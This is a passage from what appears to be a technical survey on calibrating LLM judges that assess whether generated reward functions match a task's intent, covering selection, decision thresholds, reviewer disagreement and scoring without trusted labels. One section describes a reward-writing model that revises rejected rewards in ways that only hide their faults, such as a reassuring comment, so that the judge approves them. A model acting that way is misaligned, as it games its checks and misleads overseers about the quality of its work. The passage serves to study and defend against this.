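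An average can also hide errors that cancel. If 60% of the rewards scored 0.9 are matches and so are 60% of the rewards scored 0.3, a sample with 50 of each has an average difference of zero between score and match rate, even though the scores don't distinguish matches from mismatches. Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the difference separately within ranges of the score. For decisions about training, the most important range is the one where people would train without asking anyone, so it should get most of the labels.

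### Picking the best of several

Eureka writes 16 candidate rewards at a time, and a judge could choose which one to train on. If the judge is perfectly calibrated and the candidates are independent, picking the candidate with the highest probability does not favour rewards that the judge has overrated.

Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.9 to a fifth of candidates and 0.4 to the rest, and the candidates match the task intent at those rates. In a batch of 16, at least one candidate gets 0.9 with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. Whichever 0.9 candidate people pick has a 90% chance of being a match, because the ratings of the 15 other, unrelated rewards carry no information about it.

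Selection changes which errors matter. Suppose that only 60% of the rewards at 0.9 are matches, while 40% of those at 0.4 still are. Over all candidates, the ECE is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which looks good. Among the rewards people pick, 97% are at 0.9, so the ECE is 0.97 × 0.3 = 0.29.

Candidates for the same task are rarely independent, and then even a judge that is calibrated over all rewards can mislead. Suppose that on half of the tasks, which are easy, the judge gives 0.9 to all 16 candidates and 94% of them match. On the other half it gives 0.9 to a single candidate, which matches only 26% of the time. Over all the rewards at 0.9, the share of matches is

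(16 × 0.94 + 0.26) / 17 = 0.90

But people pick one reward per task, so easy and hard tasks count equally, and only (0.94 + 0.26) / 2 = 60% of the rewards they pick match the task's intent. To catch this, researchers should select the rewards first, then label the selected ones and check calibration on those.

The nearest evidence comes from question answering. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers from their RLCR model and kept the one with the highest confidence. Average accuracy over seven datasets rose with the number of samples, though a majority vote weighted by confidence did better. This supports using stated confidence to choose between candidates, but it doesn't show that the selected answers' confidence was accurate. Majority voting also suits rewards poorly, because many candidates can share one misreading of the task.

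### Rewriting until the judge approves

Some systems, such as Auto MC-Reward, send a rejected reward back with a critique to the model that wrote it. The judge then evaluates rewards revised in response to its own critique, and a correction to the judge's probabilities that was fitted on first drafts may not apply to these revisions.

Suppose 60 of 100 first-draft rewards match the task intent, 30 have a fault that the judge notices, and 10 have a fault that it misses. The judge approves 70, and 86% of those match. The author then rewrites the other 30 until the judge approves them too. The final 100 rewards include 90 matches if every rewrite removes the fault, but only 60 if every rewrite just hides it, for example behind a reassuring comment. The judge approves all 100 in both cases, so its approvals can't be used to tell them apart.

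In practice, rewriting probably does some of both, and the balance may change with the number of rounds. People who use it should label a sample of final versions and audit them as they would rewards from a new author. Recording the number of rounds would also let them check whether rewards that took five attempts match the task's intent less often than those that took one.

### Train, discard or check

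Once the probabilities are calibrated, the expected-loss calculation used earlier gives exact thresholds. Suppose training on a bad reward incurs a loss of 9 (instead of 10, for a rounder threshold) and discarding a good one incurs a loss of 1. If the reward has probability p of being good, training has an expected loss of 9(1 − p) and discarding has an expected loss of p, so training is better when p is above 0.9. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false approval divided by the sum of the losses from a false approval and a false rejection.

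Now suppose a person can determine whether the reward matches the intent, at a loss of 0.5. Checking is better than discarding when p is above 0.5, and better than training when 9(1 − p) is above 0.5, which is when p is below about 0.94.

| Probability of a match | Train | Discard | Check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Discard |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Check |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Check |
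| 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.5 | Train |

If there is too little time to check every reward between 0.5 and 0.94, people should start with those closest to 0.9, where a check lowers the expected loss by 0.4. Checking helps little near 0.5, even though the judge seems least sure there, because discarding the reward gives about the same expected loss.

If the person checking is wrong 10% of the time, the expected loss from checking rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (p + 9(1 − p)), and checking is worthwhile only when p is between about 0.78 and 0.93.

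Poor calibration does harm when it moves a reward across a decision threshold. Suppose training on a mismatched reward loses 9 units, discarding a matching one loses 1, and nobody is available to check. If people train on rewards rated 0.9 that match only 60% of the time, they expect to lose 0.9 per reward but lose 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 on average. Discarding those rewards would have lost 0.6 each, so the error adds a loss of 300 over 100 rewards.

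When a person is available to check the reward, the same error does no harm, because checking is the right choice at both 0.9 and 0.6. The serious harm comes from overconfident probabilities above 0.94, where people skip the check.

### Who applies the threshold

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) suggests that people shouldn't give the judge these costs and ask it to make the decision itself. The researchers told ten models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong answer would lose λ points and declining to answer would earn 0. Answering scores better on average than declining only if the probability of being right is above λ / (1 + λ), so a penalty of 9 puts the threshold at 0.9. The models also had to state their confidence.

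As the penalty for wrong answers rose from 0.1 to 100, the models' stated confidence barely changed, which is correct, since a penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But the models kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, with penalties of 10 or more, their choices about whether to answer agreed with their stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. Telling them to use their confidence to make that choice made almost no difference.

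Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' choices about whether to answer and applied the threshold to their stated confidence afterwards. This improved every model's score. On a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty, GPT-5 nano went from −0.69 to almost 0, and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten scores were still below 0, the score for never answering. The models were so overconfident on these questions, with ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85, that applying the threshold correctly still led to too many answers.

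The models included several small, cheap ones, and none was judging rewards. Still, it is safer to ask the judge only for a probability, correct it on labelled rewards, and apply the costs in ordinary code. This also makes the costs easy to change. If a bad training run later costs 4.5 instead of 9, the probability above which people can train without a check falls from 0.94 to 0.89, and neither the judge nor its correction has to change.

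## When people disagree about what the task intends

A threshold, a score and a correction all rely on the assumption that each reward either matches the task's intent or doesn't. Reward B, which gives points for objects placed in a bin, doesn't fit this assumption well. Suppose seven of ten qualified reviewers call it a match, and three call it a mismatch because an arm trained on it will put half-full cups in the bin with everything else. These shares, 70% and 30%, are the reviewer distribution. The majority label is the most common answer, "match", which leaves out the three reviewers' objection.

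### Why reviewers split

A reviewer may have made a mistake. For example, one of the three might have misread the code and thought that Reward B also gives points for objects on the floor. That reviewer would change their vote after a second look, so there is a right label and the wrong one can be corrected.

The request may also have several defensible readings. "Clear the table" might or might not include a cup that somebody is still using, and a reviewer who prefers one reading may accept the other as reasonable. The person who made the request can usually say in a sentence which reading they meant.

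People may also disagree because they want different things. Someone who is still drinking wants the cup left alone, while the person who cleans the room wants the table empty. Both know what they want, so clearer wording would only make the conflict more obvious, and somebody has to decide whose wishes count.

All three kinds of disagreement can produce the same 7 to 3 vote, so votes alone can't distinguish them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had written down their reasons. Two months later, the same annotators judged the collected labels and reasons without knowing who had written them. An annotator who rejects their own earlier label and reason probably made a mistake.

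On ambiguous pairs, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times as high as on other pairs, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower. If ambiguity mainly caused mistakes, both odds should have risen. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, because Chew and colleagues used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous pairs. The drop in self-rejection is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that much of the disagreement was between people who meant the labels they gave.

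They also propose checking whether certain people consistently accept each other's reasons, after adjusting for how hard each item is and how strict each person is. Stable pairs would suggest subgroups with their own understanding of the task. For rewards, a simple version of the whole procedure would be to ask each reviewer for a one-line reason, then show them the reasons again, without names, a few weeks later.

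### Scoring against the votes

Suppose one judge states 0.95 for Reward B and another states 0.7. Their Brier scores depend on what the researchers compare them with:

| Stated probability | Against the majority label | Against one of the ten reviewers, drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.2725 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

Against the majority label, the judge that ignores the disagreement wins easily. Against a random reviewer, the judge that states the actual share wins.

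To see why, let q be the share of reviewers who call the reward a match and p the stated probability. A random reviewer says "match" with probability q, so the earlier formula for the expected Brier score gives

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the judge's error, and the second now measures how much the reviewers disagree. For Reward B, the second term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is the lowest expected score any judge can get without information about which reviewer will answer. A stated probability of 0.95 adds 0.25² = 0.0625, which raises the expected score to 0.2725.

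A Brier score of 0.21 would therefore be the best possible on a set of rewards like this one, but poor on a set where reviewers always agree. Researchers who compare judges across sets should first subtract each set's average q(1 − q) from the scores.

Using the majority label replaces q with 1 whenever q is above a half. The best answer is then 1 whether a reward gets six votes out of ten or all ten, so training a judge on majority labels would teach it to give probabilities that don't reflect disagreement. Training on the share of votes, or on one randomly drawn vote per reward, avoids this because the expected score is then lowest at p = q.

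Ten reviewers are usually a sample from a larger group, so their share is only an estimate of q. If m independent reviewers give the share r, the expected squared difference between p and r is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)/m

With one reviewer, the formula is the same as before. With ten reviewers and a true share of 0.7, the extra error is 0.021, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.14. Seven votes out of ten are compatible with a true share from about 35% to 93%. With 100 reviewers, the extra error falls to 0.0021.

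Researchers can estimate this extra error as r(1 − r)/(m − 1) and subtract it. For Reward B, that is 0.21/9, or about 0.023. The judge that stated 0.95 then has an estimated error of 0.0625 − 0.023 = 0.039. The judge that stated 0.7 gets −0.023. A true squared error can't be negative, but these estimates are correct on average over many rewards. The formula assumes that reviewers vote separately. If they discuss the reward first, ten votes may contain little more information than one.

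### Calibration against a majority

Expected calibration error (ECE) has the same problem. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues this using an ideal classifier whose probabilities equal the share of people who choose each answer. Suppose that for each of 100 rewards, 7 of 10 reviewers say it matches the task's intent and 3 say it doesn't. The ideal judge gives a 0.7 probability of a match every time, but the majority label is always "match", so its ECE is 0.3. It could reach an ECE of 0 only by giving a probability of 1 every time, which would misrepresent what the reviewers think.

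Baan and colleagues tested this on ChaosNLI, the larger collection from which the 500 sentence pairs came. Each pair has 100 votes. ChaosNLI includes only pairs on which at most three of the first five annotators agreed, so disagreement is much more common there than in ordinary data. On one part of it, with about 1,500 pairs, the ideal classifier, which matches people's views exactly, had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, an older language model trained for the task, had an ECE of 0.14, and temperature scaling cut this to 0.03. RoBERTa therefore had a far better ECE than the ideal classifier, even though it often misjudged people's views.

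They propose three measures that compare a model with the votes on each item:

- Distribution error (DistCE) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. With only two answers, it is the distance between p and q.
- Entropy error (EntCE) is the entropy of the model's probabilities minus the entropy of the votes. Entropy is highest for an even split, so a negative value means that the model is less undecided than the people.
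- The ranking score (RankCS) is the share of items on which the model puts the answers in the same order as the votes.

Three possible answers for Reward B show how these differ:

| Stated probability | DistCE | EntCE | Same order as the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.25 | −0.41 | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | No |

Distribution error detects the problems with both judges. Entropy error alone would not detect the problem with the judge that states 0.3, which has the right amount of uncertainty but leans the wrong way. The ranking score does not reflect the overconfidence of the judge that states 0.95.

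On ChaosNLI, temperature scaling nearly eliminated RoBERTa's ECE but reduced its average distribution error only from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer items had very large errors after scaling, but fewer also had almost no error. To estimate the lowest realistic error, Baan and colleagues made forecasts from 20 of the 100 votes on each pair. The error patterns of two such forecasts had a divergence of 0.004, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.611 between one of the forecasts and the temperature-scaled model.

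The paper describes distribution error as a proper scoring rule. This is true when researchers know the full distribution of votes. But with a single vote per reward, it becomes absolute error, which isn't proper. Squared error is therefore safer when votes are scarce.

### Fitting a correction to the votes

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, keep ECE but change the label. They draw one annotator's answer at random for each item, calculate the ECE, and average it over 100 such draws. Suppose annotators split 7 to 3 for "match" on each of 100 rewards. An ideal judge that states 0.7 for each reward now has an ECE near 0, because about 70 of the drawn answers are "match". Tao, Luo and colleagues argue that this reflects ordinary use, where someone sees a probability and then gets one person's answer.

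This fixes the problem with the ideal judge, but a judge that predicts the average share of approvals for every reward still gets an ECE near 0. The measures for individual items would show how far its predictions are from the votes on each reward.

Tao and colleagues then consider fitting temperature scaling to majority labels. The first part of their argument uses a hypothetical case in which 70% of reviewers approve certain rewards and the judge gives each of these a 0.9 probability of matching intent. The majority label is always "match", so lowering the temperature improves the log score on these rewards by moving 0.9 towards 1. If the judge is scored against the votes instead, raising the temperature is better because it moves 0.9 towards 0.7. Clear-cut rewards also affect the final temperature, but fitting to majority labels still gives a lower temperature than fitting to the votes.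 This part assumes that the judge starts out more confident than the share of reviewers who agree with it.

The judge's error also grows with the disagreement among reviewers if the judge is about equally confident on disputed and undisputed rewards. A corrected probability of 0.95 is off by 0.05 when 90% of reviewers approve, and by 0.35 when 60% do. These results apply to individual items under simplifying assumptions, and they don't prove that the ECE over a whole set must get worse.

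In the paper's toy example, points on a plane form three clusters, and annotators disagree only about the middle one, where 70% choose one label and 30% another. Temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced the ECE against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the ECE against randomly drawn labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which would turn a probability of 0.9 into 0.97. Platt scaling and a binning method raised the ECE against randomly drawn labels by almost the same amount. Anyone who checked only against majority labels would have thought all three corrections worked.

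The results on real votes are less dramatic. This table gives the ECE against randomly drawn labels for an image classifier on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with about 51 votes each, and for a version of RoBERTa on ChaosNLI:

| Temperature fitted to | CIFAR-10H | ChaosNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no correction) | 4.97% | 27.79% |
| Majority labels | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| All votes | 1.51% | 3.22% |
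| One random vote per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |

Here majority labels helped, because both models were so overconfident at the start that they needed a higher temperature whether it was fitted to the majority labels or to the votes. But the correction from majority labels was too small. On the photographs, fitting to the majority labels gave a temperature of 2.03, while fitting to the votes gave 3.18.

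A more flexible correction didn't solve this. Fitted to majority labels, it did slightly worse than temperature scaling on both sets (4.46% and 11.55%). Fitted to the votes, the same correction reached 1.25% and 2.57%. What mattered was the choice of labels, and extra flexibility only helped the correction follow the wrong ones more closely. (The study also reports gains on two sets of skin images, but there it simulated the annotators.)

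In the last row of the table, one vote per item was enough to fit a single temperature, because errors in individual votes average out over thousands of items. Researchers with a small budget should therefore get a better temperature from 300 reviews spread over 300 generated rewards than from 300 reviews spread over 30. But one vote per reward doesn't show which rewards people disagree about, so researchers would still want several reviewers on some of them.

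If only the majority labels remain, Tao and colleagues suggest softening them. They measure the average probability the model gives to answers other than the majority label, and spread that amount evenly over all the answers. If a judge choosing between two answers gives the majority label 0.85 on average, the target for that label becomes 0.85 + 0.15/2 = 0.925. This cut the ECE to 1.57% on the photographs and 4.16% on ChaosNLI. However, the method uses the model's uncertainty as an estimate of human disagreement, and a judge's uncertainty about a reward may have little to do with how reviewers would vote.

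### Letting reviewers mark both answers

The vote on Reward B also depends on the form reviewers fill in. A reviewer who finds both readings reasonable has to choose one if the form offers only "match" and "mismatch". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this a forced choice and compares it with letting reviewers mark every answer they consider reasonable.

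Suppose ten reviewers assess Reward B and a second reward, Reward C, in both ways:

| | Reward B | Reward C |
|---|---|---|
| Only "match" is reasonable | 4 | 7 |
| Both answers are reasonable | 4 | 0 |
| Only "mismatch" is reasonable | 2 | 3 |
| "Match" when forced to choose | 7 | 7 |

Four reviewers accept both answers for Reward B, and three of them happen to choose "match" when forced to pick one. The forced vote is then 7 to 3 for both Reward B and Reward C, although reviewers are firmly divided over Reward C and more flexible about Reward B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if nobody makes a mistake, forced choices don't reveal which answers people find reasonable unless the form has an option for every combination of answers. Adding "either, depending on the reading" would be enough here.

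Forcing a choice between "match" and "mismatch" can also make a good judge appear inaccurate. Suppose a judge and the reviewers find both answers reasonable for the same rewards, but when forced to choose, the judge tends to pick "mismatch" and the reviewers tend to pick "match". The judge will appear to disagree with people who would have accepted its answer. In simulations where people and judges leaned in opposite directions, agreement with the majority label poorly predicted which judge would make the same decisions as people.

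In the simulations, using one rating per item led to a different decision from the whole population's on 30% of items. Going from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than changing the measure of agreement did. One rating per item on a form that covered every combination of answers worked as well as three on an incomplete form.

Guerdan and colleagues also compared five older models as judges of toxic comments. The existing human ratings were forced choices, and one option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The form did not record what share of the people who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several assumptions and found that the best judge depended on the share they assumed. If it was 20% or less, the best judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the usual measure also ranked first. If it was 30%, Claude agreed with people's decisions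 on 55% of comments, while Mistral Small agreed on 84%.

The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges selected using forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using the fuller ratings.

None of these tasks involves generated rewards, but probabilities about generated rewards have the same ambiguity. For Reward B, the chance that a random reviewer accepts only "match" is 0.4, the chance that they pick "match" when forced to choose one label is 0.7, and the chance that they consider "match" reasonable is 0.8. The judge's prompt has to specify which of these probabilities the judge should give.

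### Whose intent the probability describes

Even with a fixed form, the right probability depends on who decides. Suppose that in a large group of reviewers, 70% would call Reward B a match and 30% would call it a mismatch. A judge that knows this should give a different answer to each of these questions:

| Who has to call it a match | Probability |
|---|---|
| Two random reviewers, both of them | 0.49 |
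| One random reviewer | 0.70 |
| Most of three random reviewers | 0.78 |
| Most of five random reviewers | 0.84 |
| Most of the whole group | 1 |

If 70% of a group would approve a reward, the probability that most of a randomly chosen panel of three would approve it is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Panels of three would therefore label about 22% of such rewards as mismatches. If a study uses these labels as "the majority view", a judge that correctly predicts the whole group's majority will look overconfident.

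The person who set the task isn't in the table, because other people's votes don't determine what she wants. If nothing else is known about her, 0.7 is a sensible estimate. But she probably has a definite view about the cup, so the answer for her is yes or no. A judge that has read her earlier complaint about cold coffee left on tables might reasonably state 0.95. With enough information about her, the judge's expected Brier score could be close to 0, even though the reviewers disagree.

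*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga et al., 2025) describes the opposite risk. Training on many people's preferences moves a model towards what the average person wants, which works well for people close to the average and badly for someone with unusual wishes. A judge trained this way may predict reviewers' votes well and still be wrong about what the person who set the task wants.

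### Two groups behind one average

The ten reviewers may come from different groups. Suppose five of them clean the room and five eat there. All five cleaners call Reward B a match, but only two of the diners do. The average is still 0.7, although the rate is 1.0 among cleaners and 0.4 among diners. The overall majority label is "match", even though most of the diners disagree.

A judge that states 0.7 for everyone has an expected Brier score of 0.09 with the cleaners and 0.33 with the diners, an average of 0.21. If it states 1 for the cleaners and 0.4 for the diners, the scores fall to 0 and 0.24, an average of 0.12. So 0.09 of the 0.21 that seemed unavoidable came from treating the two groups as one, and the other 0.12 came from disagreement within the groups.

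The groups' probabilities also lead to different actions. With the losses from the previous section, the best action is training at 1, discarding at 0.4 and asking at the average of 0.7. The average depends on who is on the panel, and would be 0.88 with eight cleaners and two diners voting at the same rates.

Five people per group is too few to be sure that the groups really differ. If the seven approvals fell at random among the ten reviewers, all five members of one group would approve in a sixth of cases. Researchers would need to see the same pattern over many rewards, and they can check for it only if they record who cast each vote.

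Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd-Calibrator*, warn that majority voting removes minority opinions from the data, for example in hate speech detection. For hate speech, their system learns to predict the votes of individual annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 examples, then combines the predictions into an estimate of the crowd's views. If the main model's probabilities are far from this estimate, the system withholds the model's answer. The system did about as well as existing methods on hate speech and better on a sentence-pair task.

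Hardly anyone will have reviewed 2,000 generated rewards, so predicting individual reviewers is probably unrealistic for now. But Khurana and colleagues noticed that a model can closely match the crowd when the crowd itself has no clear answer, so they also tried a version that withholds answers when the model's probabilities are spread out. The same problem applies to rewards, because a judge's estimate that 70% of reviewers approve Reward B can be exactly right and still not justify training on it.

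### Opinion as a standard of correctness

Predicting votes may seem the wrong goal for a judge. If seven of ten reviewers approve a reward because they fail to notice that it gives points for broken cups, the reward is still a mismatch. Scored against those votes, a judge that outputs a 0.7 probability of a match would do better than a more accurate judge that outputs 0.05. Lahiri's reviewers made this kind of mistake when they gave their top label to a specification that accepted incomplete answers.

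The reply is that a task's intent consists of what people want, so on some questions a judge can only be right or wrong about what people want. For example, testing the code can't establish whether a half-full cup belongs in the bin. Kobalczyk and colleagues similarly treat whether a solution meets the stated requirements as objective, but hold that people can reasonably differ over which they prefer of the solutions that do.

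Both points seem right, but they apply to different parts of the judgement. Whether Reward B gives points for a cup in the bin is a fact about the code, so running the code is a much better test than a vote, but a vote is a direct way to find out whether people accept that outcome. Researchers can therefore show reviewers possible outcomes, such as a photograph of the cup lying on its side in the bin, and use a program to check which outcomes earn points. Reviewers who see the spilled coffee may also vote differently from reviewers who only read the code.

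The prompt suggested earlier for Reward B separates these parts with one question about the code and another about whether two people would disagree. If the cup is the only disputed outcome, and 70% of people would accept it in the bin, two people chosen at random will disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A judge that predicts the vote perfectly should answer 42 to the second question.

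The reply has limits even for outcomes. Votes measure the task's intent only if the voters are the people whose intent counts, and hired reviewers may be a poor substitute for the people who use the table. Even a judge calibrated to the right people's votes predicts only what they want, which may not be good for them or fair to others.

### Asking a clarifying question

When a request has several reasonable readings, it is often easier to ask the person who made it than to estimate how many people favour each one. Kobalczyk and colleagues call a request ambiguous if some of the solutions that meet its stated requirements would be unacceptable to that person. Their method chooses what to ask:

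1. A language model writes a varied set of solutions that fit the request so far.
2. It writes several possible questions.
3. For each question, the model or a program works out which answer each solution implies.
4. The system asks the question whose answers divide the solutions most evenly.
5. It adds the person's answer to the request, and the process can start again with the solutions that still fit.

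If all the solutions are equally likely to be what the person wants, a question that divides them evenly removes the most uncertainty on average. Suppose a model has written 16 rewards for clearing the table, and half of them give points for putting a half-full cup in the bin. Asking about the cup leaves eight rewards either way, which gives one bit of information. If only one of the 16 requires the arm to return to its starting position, asking about that gives 0.34 bits on average and will probably leave 15 rewards.

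Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on a game in which a model guesses an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. It led to better guesses than letting the model write a question or pick the best of five it had written. Treating all the candidate animals as equally likely also worked much better than weighting them by the model's own probabilities. It makes sense to be cautious about those probabilities for rewards too, since the reading of a request that a model rates most likely may not be the one the person meant.

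Their other experiment used programming tasks. The model either proposed a test for the user to confirm or reject, or gave an input and asked for the correct output. After four questions, programs were more accurate when the method had chosen the questions. But a reference program supplied the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would answer such questions. It also used older models, and the method helped the more capable ones less, so current models may already ask good questions without it.

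For Reward B, the equivalent of a proposed test is to show someone a picture of the cup in the bin and ask, "Would you accept this?" If they say no, Reward B is a mismatch and its author knows what to change; if they say yes, the remaining doubt is about the code. Either answer becomes a labelled case for an acceptance test, so every later reward for the same task can be run against it.

The method doesn't decide whether a request is ambiguous or when to stop asking questions. The thresholds for checking a reward can help with that. With the same losses, another question is worth asking only while the probability of a match is between about 0.5 and 0.94.

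The method can choose a useful question only if the solutions differ in the relevant way. If all 16 rewards put half-full cups in the bin, no question about cups will separate them, and the method will choose a question about something else. Telling the model to produce a diverse and representative set made its guesses more varied in the animal game, but if the model never generates a solution that leaves a cup on the table, the method won't ask about that option. Someone who knows the room could add a few outcomes by hand.

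Asking a question also reveals only the views of the people asked. If the cleaners and the diners are both asked about the cup, they will probably give different answers, and asking more about what "clear the table" means will not reconcile them. It may still help to ask each group why. If the diners object only because they are still drinking, a reward for leaving half-full cups during lunch and clearing them afterwards might suit everyone.

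## Scoring without a trusted answer

Even when there is a fact about whether a reward matches the task's intent, researchers may have no reliable way to check it for hundreds of rewards. Stronger tests can sometimes supply better labels, but without them researchers may have only one hurried reviewer's vote, a weak test suite or another model's judgement.

Suppose such a label wrongly rejects 30% of matches and wrongly passes 10% of mismatches. If a reward has probability p of being a match, the chance of a "match" label is

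0.7p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.6p

A judge that assigns a match a probability of 1 would therefore get its best expected Brier score by reporting 0.7, and one that assigns 0.8 would get its best by reporting 0.58. Scoring against these labels favours judges that predict the labeller's mistakes over judges that report their own probabilities.

### Correcting for the label's errors

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, remove this bias by replacing each penalty with a mixture of the penalties for both possible answers. Let f be the share of matches that the label wrongly rejects, and m the share of mismatches that it wrongly passes. Let S₁ be the judge's penalty if the reward is a match, and S₀ its penalty if the reward is a mismatch. The corrected scores are:

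- for a "match" label, ((1 − m)S₁ − fS₀) / (1 − f − m)
- for a "mismatch" label, ((1 − f)S₀ − mS₁) / (1 − f − m)

To see that these average to the true score, take a reward that is a match. Its label is "match" with probability 1 − f and "mismatch" with probability f, so the expected corrected score is

[(1 − f)((1 − m)S₁ − fS₀) + f((1 − f)S₀ − mS₁)] / (1 − f − m)

The two S₀ terms cancel. The S₁ terms add up to (1 − f)(1 − m) − fm, which equals 1 − f − m, so the whole expression is S₁. For a mismatch, the label is "match" with probability m, and the expected score is

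[m((1 − m)S₁ − fS₀) + (1 − m)((1 − f)S₀ − mS₁)] / (1 − f − m)

Now the S₁ terms cancel and S₀ remains. This holds for any base rate and any penalty, so a strictly proper rule stays strictly proper after the correction.

Suppose the judge states 0.8. Its Brier penalty is 0.04 if the reward is a match and 0.64 if it isn't. With f = 0.3 and m = 0.1, the corrected scores are:

- for a "match" label, (0.9 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.64) / 0.6 = −0.26
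- for a "mismatch" label, (0.7 × 0.64 − 0.1 × 0.04) / 0.6 = 0.74

The scores average 0.7 × (−0.26) + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.04 for matches and 0.1 × (−0.26) + 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.64 for mismatches, the same as the Brier scores with correct labels. A real Brier score can't be negative, so −0.26 can't be interpreted as the score for a single reward. It offsets the 0.74 that the judge gets for a good answer when a match is wrongly labelled.

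Corrected scores are noisy because the two possible values are far apart. The correction increases their difference from S₀ − S₁, which is 0.6 here, to (S₀ − S₁) / (1 − f − m), which is 1. For matches rated 0.8, the standard deviation of the corrected score is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.46. Even over 100 such matches, the average has a standard error of 0.046, which is larger than the true score of 0.04.

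If both error rates were 40%, the difference would be 3, and reaching the same precision would require about ten times as many rewards. When the rates add up to 1, matches and mismatches are equally likely to get a "match" label, so the label carries no information and the formula divides by zero.

### Estimating the error rates

The simplest way to estimate f and m is to check some of the rewards carefully and count the label's mistakes on them. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project with a similar mix of easy and laborious answers. Participants forecast whether findings from about 3,000 social-science publications would replicate, but the project planned only about 250 replications. It chose surrogate scoring rules as one way to score the forecasts that nobody would check. For generated rewards, a full training run could serve as the replication.

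Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the rates with no trusted answers at all, from how often reviewers agree. Suppose 60% of the rewards are matches, and three reviewers vote on each one, all with f = 0.3 and m = 0.1. The chances that one, two or three of them all vote "match" are:

- c₁ = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46
- c₂ = 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.298
- c₃ = 0.6 × 0.7³ + 0.4 × 0.1³ = 0.2062

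Researchers can observe these three numbers and use them to calculate the shares of "match" votes among matches and among mismatches. The two shares add up to (c₃ − c₁c₂) / (c₂ − c₁²), which is 0.8, and their product is (c₁c₃ − c₂²) / (c₂ − c₁²), which is 0.07. The shares must then be 0.7 and 0.1.

The votes don't show which share belongs to the matches. They would look the same if 40% of the rewards were matches and the reviewers approved 10% of those. Knowing whether most of the rewards are matches is enough to decide which share is theirs. Liu and Chen prove that agreement among four or more reviewers adds no further information.

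On seven sets of questions that people had answered, each participant's estimated Brier score typically differed from the score based on the real answers by about 0.04 to 0.14, depending on the set. That is accurate enough to separate good participants from bad ones, but not to separate judges whose scores differ by 0.01. The estimated scores also tracked the true ones in a forecasting competition with more than 1,000 participants.

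The estimated error rates were less reliable. They were close for questions about state capitals, but too low for general knowledge (35% and 31%, when the true rates were 49% and 45%) and for skin lesions (13% and 29%, against true rates of 29% and 43%). One likely reason is that people make the same mistakes on hard questions. The squares and cubes in the equations are valid only if reviewers err independently, so extra agreement from shared mistakes makes the estimated error rates too low.

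Assuming error rates that are too low leaves some of the bias in place. If the label wrongly rejects 30% of matches but researchers assume 10%, a judge that gives matches a probability of 0.8 gets an average score of 0.19 on them instead of 0.04.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores a report by how well it predicts another participant's report, without using a correct answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser published the original method in 2005. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (Ghosh, Ligett and colleagues, 2018) describes how it pairs each participant with another and applies a proper scoring rule to the prediction that the first participant's report implies about the second's.

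With the three reviewers above, a reviewer who thinks a reward is a match can expect a second reviewer to vote "match" with probability 0.298 / 0.46, or about 0.65. A reviewer who thinks it is a mismatch can expect that vote with probability 0.3. The scheme therefore treats a vote of "match" as a forecast of 0.65 and a vote of "mismatch" as a forecast of 0.3, and gives each forecast a Brier score against the second reviewer's vote. If the second reviewer is honest, the first reviewer's expected penalty is lower for an honest vote than for a dishonest one. It is 0.23 rather than 0.35 for a reviewer who believes "match", and 0.21 rather than 0.33 for one who believes "mismatch".

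This version requires the designer to know in advance how votes relate to each other, although later versions relax that requirement. Honest voting is also a reviewer's best strategy only if the others vote honestly. If all the reviewers vote "match" without reading the code, each gets a penalty of (1 − 0.65)², or about 0.12, while honest reviewers average 0.22. No reviewer gains by switching, since a lone "mismatch" vote would get a penalty of 0.49.

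Liu and Chen cite an experiment in which participants settled on dishonest strategies more often than on the honest one. Some newer schemes ensure that no other strategy scores higher than honesty, but at least one other strategy still scores equally well.

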